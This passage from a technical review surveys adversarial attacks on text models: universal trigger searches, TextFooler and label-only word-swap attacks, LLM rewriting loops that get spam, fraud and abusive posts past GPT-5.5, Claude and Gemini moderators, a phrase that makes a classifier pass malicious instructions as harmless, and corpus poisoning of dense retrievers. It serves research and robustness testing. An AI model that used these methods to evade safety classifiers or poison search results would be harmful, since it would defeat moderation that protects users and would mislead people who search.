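Attacks that swapped whole words were much harder. Against a classifier of film-review sentences, the researchers allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also barred changes to common function words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these limits they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly. In one, a reviewer says the film's title, *Enigma*, is a good name for something so obtuse. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier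 label the review positive.

The 2% figure fits the later finding by Morris and colleagues that strict limits on changes in meaning block most word swaps. But the search that produced the figure made at most two swaps and never tested its candidates exactly, so a stronger search might have found more examples under the same limits.

### One phrase for many inputs

HotFlip runs a new search for each text. Wallace and colleagues instead looked for a universal trigger, a short phrase that causes the same error when added to almost any input. This is a greater threat, because someone with the model's weights can find the phrase once and share it with people who can then use it without the weights.

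The search for a trigger starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of each input in a batch. The attacker averages the gradient over the batch, uses it to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the trigger, and tests them by their true loss on the whole batch. This favours triggers that work on many inputs over those that work on only a few.

When attacking a sentiment classifier, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, it fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

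They also attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack needed only one word, placed in front of the second sentence. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The attack used the gradients of the first two models but not the third's.

| Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings (not used in the search) |
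|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

Some of these may not be errors. A reader could take "nobody" before "a man is outdoors" as a denial, and then the second sentence no longer follows. That can't explain the effect of "championship", which is almost as large even though the word doesn't deny anything.

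A better explanation lies in the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they appeared with each label than chance would predict, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. They then added other words that ranked highly for contradiction, without using the gradient search. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut the second model's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker who can count words in the training data may therefore not need the model's weights.

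The triggers rarely made a model label an unrelated or contradictory sentence as following from the first. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associated this label with words shared by the two sentences, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

For question answering, the researchers added a trigger to each paragraph to make the model return an answer they had chosen, and counted a success only when the model's answer matched it exactly. A trigger that surrounded "new york" with words such as "where" and "area" succeeded on 46.7% of "where" questions. Changing only "new york" to "los angeles" raised this to 49.2%. When they cut each question down to just "where", the trigger worked every time. The model was relying heavily on the type of answer the question word called for, and too little on the rest of the question.

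These triggers transferred less reliably. The "where" trigger worked on only 5.9% of questions against a model with ELMo embeddings. A trigger made against two copies of the original model, trained from different random starts, raised the rate to 30.7%, but on "when" questions the same approach lowered it from 31.4% to 24.8%.

All of these models are now obsolete, but the method still works on newer classifiers. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used *TROPT*, a toolkit for this kind of search, to make one phrase that caused a recent Meta classifier to label most unseen malicious instructions as harmless.

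### Searching over probabilities

An attacker can also give every token a probability at each position and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, instead of picking one token at a time. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) feed the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If the current token in the earlier example has a probability of 0.9 and candidate A has 0.1, the model receives 0.9 × (0.2, 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.23, 0.37). No token has that embedding, but ordinary gradient descent works because the probabilities can change by small amounts.

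The final text must contain real tokens, so the method has to avoid solutions that work only as blends. It gives each token j at a position a score sⱼ and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

pⱼ = exp((sⱼ + nⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((sₖ + nₖ)/T)

Each n is a fresh random number, and T is a constant called the temperature. When T is small, one token usually gets nearly all the probability, and which token that is varies with the noise. The search therefore has to find scores that fool the model on many samples, each close to real text. Two further terms in the loss penalise text to which a language model assigns low probability and text whose embeddings differ from the original's.

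The scores start much higher for the original words. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attacker draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and tests each on the model, stopping at the first that fools it. This is the same exact check as before, but done at the end. The whole process took about 20 seconds per example.

Against BERT, the attack cut accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5% and on IMDB film reviews from 93.0% to 3.0%. Guo and colleagues also used the probabilities in a transfer attack. They optimised them on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 sampled texts per input on BERT, using only the labels BERT returned. Accuracy on news topics fell to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries.

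The evidence that these texts kept their meaning is weaker. Their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.82 on news topics and 0.92 on IMDB. Both are below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues required, although the scores may not be directly comparable.

Some of the published examples are doubtful too. In one pair, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits, and the second says there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model's answer moved from contradiction to entailment. The edit removed the contradiction, so the model was right to stop predicting one. The method also can't insert or delete tokens, which limits how natural its edits can be.

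### When the tokens don't survive as text

All of these searches work on tokens, but a deployed system normally receives text and splits it into tokens itself. The resulting tokens may differ from the ones the attacker optimised. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives an example where a search finds the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef", so the model receives an input that the attacker never tested.

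This harms some attacks more than others. Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of their tokens changed in this way, for example from "jui" and "cy" to "juic" and "y", but that the adversarial examples generally still worked. Their attack starts from ordinary text and penalises unlikely wording, which probably helps.

Strings of unrelated word fragments are more likely to change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. In an example from Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), BERT's tokenizer turns the fragments "se", "rc" and "itia" into "ser", "cit" and "ia". Their attack converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens change. Without this check, its success rate against a search model fell from 84.6% to 74.4%. They also attribute much of the weakness of an earlier attack on search models to such token changes. That attack did better when they fed its tokens directly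 to the model, but a real attacker who can only submit text could not do this.

The first or last token of the crafted piece can merge with the text next to it, so the usual check, which looks only at that piece, misses some token sequences that no text could produce. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models, checks the whole input instead. Across 750,000 candidates, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than the usual check. The problem affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the usual check were impossible.

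Reserved tokens, such as the marker that pads short inputs to a fixed length, can cause a similar failure. A search may select one, but some systems treat it as ordinary characters when a user types it. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore exclude reserved tokens from the search. A tester can catch both problems by saving each successful example as text and submitting it through the same interface a user would have.

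### Comparing the search methods

Papers that introduce a new search method usually test it under their own conditions, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 methods the same computation limit and ranked them by the lowest loss each one reached. They mainly tested the methods on chat models' refusals, then repeated the comparison on four embedding models, where each method was used to choose 30 tokens that brought a passage closer to a group of search queries. The two rankings were very similar (correlation 0.94).

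Four of the methods show how much the gradient and the exact test each contribute. The ranks come from the main test, where a gap of less than about 1.5 places could be due to chance.

| Method | How it chooses candidates | Tests them exactly? | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | Yes | About 3 |
| GCG | Gradient | Yes | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of the gradient | Yes | About 5 |
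| HotFlip | Gradient | No | Last |

HotFlip, which follows the gradient without testing candidates, did significantly worse than every other method, including those that test candidates chosen at random. The gradient still helped, since PAL finished about two places ahead of RAL, its gradient-free version. But RAL also tested fewer candidates per round (32 against 128), which may explain part of the gap. On the embedding models, PAL averaged 2.31 and GCG 3.14, a difference too small to show which is better.

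The methods' ranking changed with the amount of computation. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget, but the ranking at a thirtieth of the full budget correlated only moderately (0.58) with the final one. Some methods improve quickly and then stall, so a short test can favour a method that others would overtake in a longer one.

Guo and colleagues' probability-based method was among the weaker ones in the main test. But it was built to make small, fluent edits to an existing text, and each search in that test started from random tokens, with no original text to preserve. The ranking is therefore a good guide for writing a free-standing trigger or passage, but a poor one for altering a real review without changing its meaning.

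## Fooling text classifiers with queries alone

A black-box attacker can submit altered texts and read the classifier's outputs, but has no access to its gradients. If the output includes a probability, the attacker can measure how much a word matters by deleting it and seeing how far the probability falls. If the output is only a label, the attacker usually starts with an altered text that already gets the wrong label, then makes it more similar to the original while keeping the label wrong.

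### How TextFooler works

TextFooler is the best-known attack that uses probabilities. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at a conference in 2020, set out the method:

1. Query the classifier with the original text, then with each word deleted in turn. A word's importance is the drop in the probability of the correct label. If the deletion flips the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts too.
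2. Rank the words by importance, leaving out common function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings designed to place synonyms close together. Keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder finds the result too different.
5. Query the classifier with the texts that remain. If any of them flips the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

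An invented example shows the procedure. A classifier gives the review "A gripping film with a clever script" a 0.94 probability of being positive. Deleting each word gives these scores:

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| gripping | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| script | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The other three words are function words, so the attack leaves them alone. It starts with "clever" and then moves to "gripping":

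| Word | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| clever | cleverly | Rejected, because it is an adverb |
| clever | sly | Rejected, because the sentence similarity is too low |
| clever | smart | 0.91 |
| clever | crafty | 0.66, kept as the lowest |
| gripping | thrilling | 0.59 |
| gripping | grasping | 0.38, with a sentence similarity of 0.84 |
| gripping | riveting | 0.47, with a sentence similarity of 0.95, kept |

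Both "grasping" and "riveting" flip the label by bringing the probability below 0.5. The attack chooses "riveting" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The classifier now labels "A riveting film with a crafty script" negative, with 0.53 confidence. The attack used 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates. It is greedy, meaning it never goes back to check whether "crafty" is still needed.

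Anyone who reruns the attack will find two details reported inconsistently. The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, but Morris and colleagues took 0.5 as the original setting. In the paper's prose, the sentence encoder compares each new text with the original text, but in its pseudocode, it compares each new text with the current version. Comparing with the current version would let the text drift further from the original with every swap.

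### What it did to BERT

The researchers tested TextFooler on 1,000 examples from each dataset. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, and made about 1,134 queries per review. Ranking the words took about 215 of those queries, one per word, and most of the rest tested replacements.

TextFooler needed fewer queries on short texts but had to change a larger share of the words. On MR's single sentences, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with 166 queries and changed 16.7% of the words. Morris and colleagues later found that many of TextFooler's altered texts did not clearly keep their original meaning.

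Most of the attack's effect came from ranking the words. When the attack changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR sentences correctly. The sentence-similarity check made much less difference. Without it, accuracy on IMDB fell to 11.2% instead of 13.6%, and the attack needed 884 queries.

On a collection of real and fake news articles, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. The researchers could easily make a real article look fake, but making a fake one look real was much harder. Someone spreading fake news needs the harder change, so the 19.3% figure understates the classifier's robustness to that attacker.

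### Genetic search

A greedy search can get stuck if the best first swap isn't part of the best combination. Alzantot and colleagues (2018) instead used a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered texts. It favours the texts closest to fooling the classifier, combines the changes from pairs of them, and adds new random swaps. If "gripping" is replaced in one text and "clever" in another, the combined text may have both replacements. A language model filters out replacement words that don't fit their surroundings.

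Against an older neural network on IMDB reviews, the genetic search succeeded 97.0% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1%. These figures are for whole systems with different limits. When Morris and colleagues made the limits equal, the genetic search did slightly better.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a recent version of this attack, called GAversary. It randomly chooses which words to change and picks replacements by how well they fit the four words on either side. The paper compares GAversary with BAE, which uses a masked language model, and A2T, which swaps synonyms.

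| Attack on BERT, MR sentences | Accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |

GAversary fooled BERT more often than A2T did, but it also changed more words and had no limit on part of speech or similarity to the original. A2T is an odd baseline for a black-box attack because it uses gradients to rank words. Singh and colleagues did not run TextFooler, which had cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on the same dataset while changing 16.7% of the words. The gap is wider on news topics, where GAversary left BERT with 73.2% accuracy after changing 12.3% of the words, and TextFooler left it with 12.5% after changing 22.0%. The two papers used different samples and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the newer GAversary is stronger than the 2020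 TextFooler attack.

### Masked language models and character noise

BERT-Attack, also from 2020, takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The replacements therefore depend on the sentence, unlike those from a synonym table. Like TextFooler, the attack ranks words by how much they affect the classifier's scores. It then goes through them in that order, trying the language model's predictions as substitutes.

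The suggestions can fit the sentence but still change its meaning. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, BAE changed a film review's "powerful" to "short", and in another it changed "tears" to "greed". *RL-ATTACK* (2026) objects that TextFooler, the genetic attack and BERT-Attack draw their candidates from general resources without accounting for the particular classifier's weaknesses.

Character attacks add, delete, repeat or swap letters or punctuation marks. TextBugger, which mixes these edits with word swaps, fooled an older neural network on 86.7% of IMDB reviews while changing 6.9% of the words. Typos are a quick way to fool a classifier that has never seen the misspelt word, and readers can usually work out the intended word, but typos make the text look careless.

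Testing every word of a very long document takes too many queries. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Breaking the Reviewer*, where they attacked language models that score scientific papers. They first asked the model to review the unaltered paper, then looked for strings of text that the review shared with the paper. They edited characters, words and style only in those passages, assuming the model had given them the most weight. Because the model gives scores rather than a label, they counted an attack as successful if it raised the total score by at least one point.

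### When the classifier returns only a label

When a classifier returns only a label, an attacker usually learns nothing from deleting one word, because the label stays the same. Most label-only attacks therefore apply the Boundary Attack's approach to words. They first replace words with random synonyms until the label flips, which often damages the text badly. They then put back original words and try closer synonyms, keeping only changes that leave the label wrong.

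In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on BERT that see only the predicted label did better than attacks that see probabilities when both had the same number of queries. All five label-only attacks in their comparison had the same success rate because they started with the same random replacements.

| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
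|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (uses probabilities) | 13.7% | 73.2% | 40.3% | 75.0% |
| TextBugger (uses probabilities) | 32.6% | 63.3% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Label-only attacks | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% |

TextFooler makes one query for every word before it changes anything, which uses more than half of a 400-query budget on an average IMDB review. Random replacement changes many words at once and often flips the label within a few queries, but it does more damage to the text. With 50 queries on MR, TextFooler changed 11.4% of the words in its successful examples, while the label-only attacks changed between 14.0% and 31.0%.

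Guo and colleagues' own method, LBA, did best on this measure. It counts how often a change at each position has flipped the label and uses the counts to choose which new texts to query. Ten volunteers labelled a sample of texts made with budgets of 100 queries for MR and 700 for IMDB. They gave LBA's altered IMDB reviews the original sentiment 90.6% of the time, but its altered MR sentences only 70.4% of the time. In many of the successes on short sentences, the sentiment may therefore really have changed or become unclear.

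How much an attack may change the text again matters more than the choice of attack. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also tested label-only attacks on BERT with 100 queries, including LeapAttack, which appears in both studies. On MR, LeapAttack succeeded 93.6% of the time in the LBA tests, where it changed 17.0% of the words, and 37.6% of the time in Liang and colleagues' tests, where it changed 5.0%. The gap probably comes mainly from how much editing each study allowed.

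PivotAttack looks for a small set of words that, when kept, rarely let the label change, however the other words are altered, rather than starting from damaged text. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the set was "great" and "character". The attack then replaces words from that set. On MR, it succeeded 47.5% of the time against BERT, the highest rate of the eight attacks compared.

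A tester shouldn't rely on one attack, even if its average success rate is high. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, found that label-only attacks succeed on partly different inputs, and that a weak attack can succeed on inputs where stronger ones fail. They ran three attacks in sequence under a shared query budget. If one attack failed, the next started again from the original text. They chose the sequence once, using BERT and the MR dataset, and it beat the single attacks on other datasets and classifiers. The success rate of any single attack therefore probably understates how many inputs are vulnerable.

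### When language models became the classifiers

A large language model can classify text from an instruction alone, with no training on labelled examples, but it can be easier to fool than a model fine-tuned for the task. Liang and colleagues used PivotAttack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning it for each task. On Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, the attack's success rate was 93.5% before fine-tuning and 46.2% after. On Yelp reviews, it was 16.1% before and 3.9% after. Fine-tuning lowered the rate on all five datasets, and on four of them the fine-tuned model was harder to fool than BERT.

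Simple edits fool larger models much less often. PromptAttack, a 2023 method, uses a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase the text. When Sultana and colleagues tested it on five collections of spam, abuse and fake news, it fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on at most 1.2% of inputs. Their own attack rewrites the whole text and uses each failed attempt to improve the next.

This attack uses one language model in four roles. The model explains why the target probably flagged the text, turns that explanation into instructions, rewrites the text, and scores the result's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still flags the new text or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. A simpler version skips the explanation and tailored instructions, and tells the rewriting model only whether it succeeded.

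| Task, against GPT-4o | PromptAttack | Simple loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 0% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 0% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% |

The 'full' loop cost about 7 cents per input on GPT-4o, and the simple one cost 1.5 cents. The full loop doubled the success rate on SMS spam but made little or no difference elsewhere.

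The similarity check explains part of the attack's success. Sultana and colleagues used a language model for it because embedding scores can miss a reversal of meaning. One sentence encoder gave a similarity of 0.82 to a pair of sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other calling it a complete failure. GPT-4o gave the same pair 1 out of 10. The language models also let bad rewrites through. Llama accepted short fragments, so the researchers recommend GPT-4o as the checker.

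GPT-4o was also too lenient. In one published example, a tweet that insulted someone while rating their looks was rewritten to rate "this person" without the insult. In another, the claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became the claim that the congressman supported it. A filter may be right to pass the first rewrite, and the second is a different claim that would need its own fact-check. The 96.8% for hateful tweets is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in GPT-4o. The spam results are more convincing because a spammer mostly needs the reader to respond. However, the rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. Spammers would have to restore the links and numbers, which might get the message flagged again.

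Word swaps can still fool language models if the attacker searches for them. Guo and colleagues' LBA attack fooled a small version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of MR sentences with only 50 queries per sentence. So PromptAttack's near-zero success rate is probably due more to its lack of feedback than to the kind of edit it makes. The two tests also differ in task and limits, and LBA had to change 19.8% of the words.

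### Tests on models from 2026

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test on newer models. The researchers collected 5,002 posts that had evaded moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts covered gambling and fraud, pornography, abuse, spam and disguised advertising, and their writers had already disguised the wording. The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises.

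Their attack refines one rewriting strategy for each group of posts. A language model rewrites the posts, the moderator under test gives a verdict and a short reason for each, and another model call checks whether the harmful message is still recognisable. The attacking model then proposes a new strategy and keeps it only if the group's score rises. This continues for 12 rounds, with most of the gain in the early ones.

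| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Missed after 12 rounds, message still recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |

The last column includes posts that the moderator had missed before the attack, so it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. GPT-5.5 originally caught 68.3% of the posts. The share it missed rose by 41.4 percentage points, so the attack fooled it on at least 61% of the posts it had caught. The same calculation gives at least 58% for Claude and 57% for Gemini. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable, at least to disguised Chinese posts.

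Results varied widely by subject. Against GPT-5.5, the attack reached 97.7% on gambling and fraud but 46.8% on abuse. Abuse may be harder to disguise because the insult has to stay recognisable, while an advertisement only has to lead the reader to a website or phone number.

People checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and judged 81.3% of them still harmful. The share was 83.8% among rewrites the automatic check had accepted and 77.1% among those it had rejected, so the check hardly separated harmful rewrites from harmless ones. Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound because the check rejected so many harmful rewrites. That would follow only if the check wrongly rejected more rewrites than it wrongly accepted across the whole benchmark. The sample can't show this because the researchers drew equal numbers from the two groups.

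The attacker's model matters as much as the target. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting in the main tests. When Qwen3-32B replaced it against Gemini, the attack's success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, hardly more than the 37.1% of texts that Gemini missed without rewriting. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker it fell to 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or wrote texts that broke no rules. A low success rate may show only that the attacking model was weak or refused the task. The moderator also explained each verdict to the attacker, an advantage that many real users lack.

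### Transfer between text classifiers

Word swaps transfer unevenly from one classifier to another. *Is BERT Really Robust?* tests each of three classifiers on TextFooler examples made to fool the other two. The classifiers got 10% to 25% of these examples wrong on IMDB reviews and 32% to 51% wrong on SNLI sentence pairs.

Some of those errors would have happened anyway. IMDB examples made against a simple convolutional network hardly affected BERT, which was 90.2% accurate on them and 90.9% accurate on ordinary reviews. Examples made against an older recurrent network fooled the convolutional network more often than examples made against BERT did, so the IMDB figures don't support the paper's conclusion that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best.

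Guided rewrites seem to transfer much better. Sultana and colleagues tested the texts that had fooled GPT-4o on other classifiers, mostly smaller, specialised ones. The success rate ranged from 68% on toxic comments to 100% on hateful tweets. But you would also expect perfect transfer if the similarity check had missed rewrites that removed the hatred, because every good classifier should pass those tweets.

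Jian and colleagues tested whether rewrites made to fool one of the three 2026 models also fooled the others, using 1,000 rewrites made against each. Between 49% and 55% of the rewrites got past a moderator they weren't made for. Those moderators already missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, so the transferred rewrites raised the miss rate by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with 36 to 41 for rewrites made against the moderator itself.

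## Fooling embedding models and the search systems built on them

An attack on an embedding model succeeds when two unrelated texts get embeddings that are close together. The attacker may target one text, such as a particular search query, or many, such as every query about a public figure.

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, used the term "semantic collisions" for unrelated inputs that get nearly the same output from a model, and described them as the inverse of adversarial examples. They attacked, among others, a model that decides whether two questions are paraphrases, which a website can use to merge duplicates. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, the attack generated a string that began "Pay off your mortgage" and continued with disconnected words such as "marijuana" and "scarcity". The model classified the two as paraphrases with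 at least 99% confidence.

The white-box attack first searched over word probabilities, much as Guo and colleagues did against BERT a year later. It then chose real words from left to right, testing the best candidates by their actual effect on the similarity score. To attack a search system, Song and colleagues inserted the resulting string into documents that did not answer the query. The median rank of these documents rose from 1,000 to around 10. Against a system that suggests replies in a conversation, the string became the top suggestion 99% of the time, and a version that had to read more naturally did so 86% of the time.

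Each of these strings worked for one query. People phrase the same question in many ways, so an attacker who wants searchers to find a passage needs its embedding to be close to those of many queries, including some the attacker has never seen.

### Why the best single passage aims at the average query

Let q₁ to qₙ be the embeddings of the targeted queries and p the embedding of a planted passage. Suppose the search system shows ten results. The planted passage appears for query i if qᵢ · p is greater than tᵢ, the similarity between qᵢ and the passage currently ranked tenth. The attacker wants it to appear for as many queries as possible, but usually doesn't know the thresholds because they can't read the whole collection. The number of queries for which it appears also gives no useful gradient, because a small change to p usually doesn't change that number.

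Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) therefore replace the count with the average similarity:

(1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ · p) = ( (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ ) · p = m · p

The dot product is linear, so a passage's average similarity to the queries equals its similarity to m, the mean of the query embeddings. The attacker has to compute m only once, however many queries there are. For cosine similarity, the attacker first scales every query embedding to length 1, and the best passage is then one whose embedding points in the direction of m.

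Whether this works depends on how close together the query embeddings are. If two queries' embeddings are 60 degrees apart, their mean is 30 degrees from each, and a passage in that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to both. If they are 120 degrees apart, the mean is 60 degrees from each, and the similarity is only 0.50. In both cases, no other direction has a higher average similarity to the two queries. If the tenth-placed passage has a similarity of 0.7 to each query, the planted passage appears in the top ten for both queries in the first case and for neither in the second. In the second case, the attacker would do better to aim at one of the two queries.

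With more queries, the highest average cosine one passage can reach is the length of m. For a large set of queries, this is roughly the square root of the average cosine between pairs of them. A single passage can therefore average at most about 0.8 when the average pairwise cosine is 0.64, and about 0.3 when it is 0.09.

An attacker who plants several passages can get around this limit. For the two queries at 120 degrees, two passages could each match one query perfectly. With more queries, the attacker sorts them into as many groups as there are passages and aims each passage at the mean of its group. The usual sorting method is k-means clustering, which assigns each query to the nearest group centre, recomputes the centres and repeats. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two queries is 2 minus twice their cosine, so grouping by distance is the same as grouping by similarity.

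K-means doesn't guarantee the best division. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the division that reaches the most queries is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In their comparison, k-means generally did best, although a greedy method was slightly better on some models when the attacker had few passages.

The attacker now knows where the embedding should lie, and then looks for text whose embedding lies there, using a token search that shortlists swaps by their gradient.

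### Planting passages in a collection

Corpus poisoning means adding crafted passages to a searchable collection so that they rank high. The attacker doesn't change the search model, so they only need to be able to post where the system collects its text, such as a wiki or forum.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, were the first to aim such passages at a broad set of text queries instead of one query or a few. They started each passage from 50 tokens of ordinary text. In each of 5,000 steps, they picked a position at random and looked for a token that would bring the passage closer to a group of training questions. They then added the passages to Natural Questions, which has about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million from the web. They tested the attack on questions that hadn't been used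 to craft the passages, and counted it as successful on a question if a crafted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas later reran the original code. The table shows both sets of results on Natural Questions.

| Dense retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
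|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

A single adversarial passage was retrieved for 84.2% of the questions with Contriever and for none with DPR. Contriever was trained on text without labelled question-answer pairs, while DPR and ANCE were trained on such pairs. Contriever-ms is Contriever with further training on MS MARCO. With 500 adversarial passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every model.

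The rerun confirmed most of this. The large exception is Contriever-ms, where one passage reached 48.4% of the questions instead of the 0.5% originally reported. Li and colleagues (2025) suspect a typing error in the original table. They also cut the search time from about four hours per passage to 15 minutes by aiming at the mean embedding of each batch of queries, where the original code computed a gradient for every pair of passage and query. Success rates were similar or better on most models.

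The passages also worked on subjects they were not made for. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages they had made for Contriever using Natural Questions to MS MARCO and seven other collections. The passages appeared in the results for 94.1% of the queries about finance and 97.2% of those from the question site Quora. The lowest rate was 69.6%, on a collection of arguments.

Most attackers have little use for a high-ranking passage unless it also carries a message. When the researchers began each passage with a fixed false claim about the government and chemtrails, one passage was retrieved for 11.7% of the questions on Contriever, and ten passages for 59.6%. Without the claim, the figures were 84.2% and 98.1%.

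Two other kinds of search system were harder to attack. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, never returned a crafted passage in the top 20. The best crafted passage for a group of questions was a word such as "what" repeated 50 times. ColBERT compares a separate embedding for each token instead of one for the whole passage. Fifty passages of the usual length reached 11.5% of the questions, and passages five times as long reached 20.1%.

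### Why Contriever misled earlier evaluations

Contriever is unusually easy to attack, but many early studies of corpus poisoning used it, and their results suggested that a handful of passages could take over almost any dense retriever. Contriever ranks passages by dot product, so an attacker can make a passage's embedding longer as well as pointing it in the right direction. The extra length raises the passage's score for every query whose embedding is within 90 degrees of the passage's.

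Li and colleagues (2025) measured embedding lengths on the collection of arguments. With Contriever, the embeddings of ordinary passages averaged 1.69 in length, while those of crafted passages averaged 8.51, about five times as long. At that length, a crafted passage with a cosine of only 0.16 to the query scores as high as an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.8. The limit from the two-query example then hardly matters, because a passage 60 degrees from each query can still outrank everything else.

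The researchers aimed the crafted passages in that test at the average of the collection's own passages rather than at any queries, to imitate an attacker who doesn't know what people will search for. On both Contriever models, crafted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection were enough to reach more than 80% of queries. That is about one passage in the collection of arguments and six in a collection of financial text. Embedding length probably also explains much of Zhong and colleagues' success on unfamiliar subjects, since a long enough embedding will rank high for almost any question.

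Contriever was also the only model in Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) not trained on MS MARCO, the dataset they tested it on, and even without an attack it ranked passages there about half as well as the others. Pasting the query into an unrelated passage put that passage in the top ten for 96% of queries on Contriever, compared with 31% to 90% on the other eight models.

The dot product can't be the whole explanation, because DPR and ANCE use it too. On Dragon+, another dot-product model, the crafted embeddings were only 8% longer than ordinary ones (70.87 against 65.65), and the attack without queries had little effect. ANCE normalises its output in its final layer, which probably leaves little room to stretch an embedding. But Ben-Tov and Sharif say it is still unclear why attackers can inflate embeddings so much on some models and not on others. A test on Contriever alone is therefore weak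 evidence about other retrievers, even those that use the dot product.

### GASLITE and its three changes to the search

Weak searches for adversarial text had made some models look safer than they were. In 2024 Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger search, GASLITE, to measure how badly retrievers do in the worst case. The attacker has the model's weights but can't read the document collection. Each crafted passage starts with a fixed message, and the search chooses the 100 tokens that follow it.

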